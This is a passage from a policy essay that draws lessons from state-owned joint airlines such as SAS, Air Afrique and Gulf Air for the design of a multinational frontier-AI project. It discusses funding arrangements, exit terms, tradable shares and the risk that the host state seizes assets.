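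Fear of this could hold a joint project together. A government that thought its survival depended on the project would be more likely to answer a capital call than one that wanted to save an air route to Niamey. But the same fear gives the strongest member more reason to seize control and the others more reason to prepare for it. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, already argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would lead to further "capture". Tanzanian ministers had similar worries about Kenya, though much less was at stake.

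Events could also move too fast for governments to renegotiate. Tan and colleagues contrast aircraft programmes that take decades with AI companies that release models every quarter. The Scandinavian merger took about twenty months from the appointment of the planning committee to the signing of the agreement, enough time for six or seven such releases. In one of MacAskill's scenarios, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient in a year. At that pace, the six months' notice of withdrawal required at both Air Afrique and Gulf Air would be almost useless.

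### Design choices

SAS is the best case for fixed shares. Its owners kept the 3:2:2 ratio for 55 years, so each knew what part of every bill it would pay. But fixed shares make it hard for a member to take a larger stake when its means or interest grow. Abu Dhabi offered Gulf Air more money for a larger stake, but the owners kept their equal shares. This problem would probably arise sooner in an AI project, because members' chip supplies could change a great deal in a few years.

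SAS kept workshops in Norway, and a joint AI project could offer a similar side payment by placing chips on a partner's territory and reserving them for that partner's universities and companies. If the project in the example gave away 20 of its 100 chips this way, it would be delayed by about two months. That seems a small loss if it keeps a member from leaving, though two months might matter a lot in a close race.

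**Automatic funding.** From 1951 the Scandinavian states let the SAS parents claim a limited sum each year to cover losses, so money was available before anyone had to meet. Air Afrique shows what can happen without such an arrangement. Members of an AI project could deposit several years' contributions in advance, but their parliaments would then have less power to stop funding a project that was failing or had become dangerous. Tan and colleagues want clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company doesn't deliver, and the deposits could depend on those milestones.

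**Agreed exit terms.** SAS had exit rules covering notice, price and arbitration, whereas the East African owners had to wait for the 1984 settlement. An AI project would also need to calculate the price quickly. If chips and weights lost half their value every year, property worth $100 billion at the break-up would be worth less than $1 billion after seven years. The terms would have to specify who keeps the chips, whether a leaver gets any weights, and how soon its researchers may work for a rival. Good terms make leaving easier, which is a drawback if the project needs its members to stay. Without them, a government that wanted to leave would have more reason to seize what it could reach.

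**Tradable shares.** Norway sold its shares in SAS in 2018 without taking any aircraft or closing any routes, which is the strongest evidence from airlines for Bostrom's approach. But shareholders in a limited company don't have to put in more money when the company asks, and Sweden refused to in 2022, so tradable shares make automatic funding harder to arrange. The host would also want to approve the buyers. European law kept the American firm Castlelake from taking a majority of SAS, and governments would probably be much stricter about who could own a frontier AI developer.

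Of the five, exit terms look the most useful for the effort involved, because the members could write them before anyone knew who would want to leave. Adding a page of them could improve MacAskill's draft treaty considerably. They would bind the United States only as far as it chose to accept them, since the other founders could hardly force it to hand over a data centre in Texas.

### The case against comparing AI with airlines

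The best objection to drawing lessons from airlines is that they are ordinary businesses. Their owners wanted jobs, prestige and direct flights, and none of them expected the airline to decide the balance of power. On this view, Intelsat and Airbus are much better guides. Intelsat was commercial, strategically important and dominated by the United States. Airbus brought middle powers together to build an advanced product against American competition, which is very close to what Tan and colleagues propose.

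Frontier AI is also hard for governments for reasons beyond the technology. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht accepts the logic of countries building their own models, but has questioned whether they need to, since following slightly behind the frontier might be enough. If so, a joint project could fail for lack of demand before any dispute among its owners.

The main airline findings don't depend on aircraft. An owner with 5 per cent of a project pays its whole contribution and gets 5 per cent of any profit, whatever the project produces. A host country can always keep what is on its land. Intelsat and Airbus are well known partly because they worked, so a government choosing a model should also look at joint businesses that broke up. Tan and colleagues do this to some extent by warning about troubled European projects such as Gaia-X, a cloud-computing scheme.

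Most of the ways an AI project differs from an airline also make the airlines' problems worse. Model weights are easier to take than aircraft, the strongest member has a better alternative to sharing than Kenya or Singapore had, and there is less time to negotiate. Shared fear is the main difference that could help, but the airlines offer almost no evidence about its effect. A project that frightened its members enough might hold together longer than SAS, or its host might leave in the first serious crisis.
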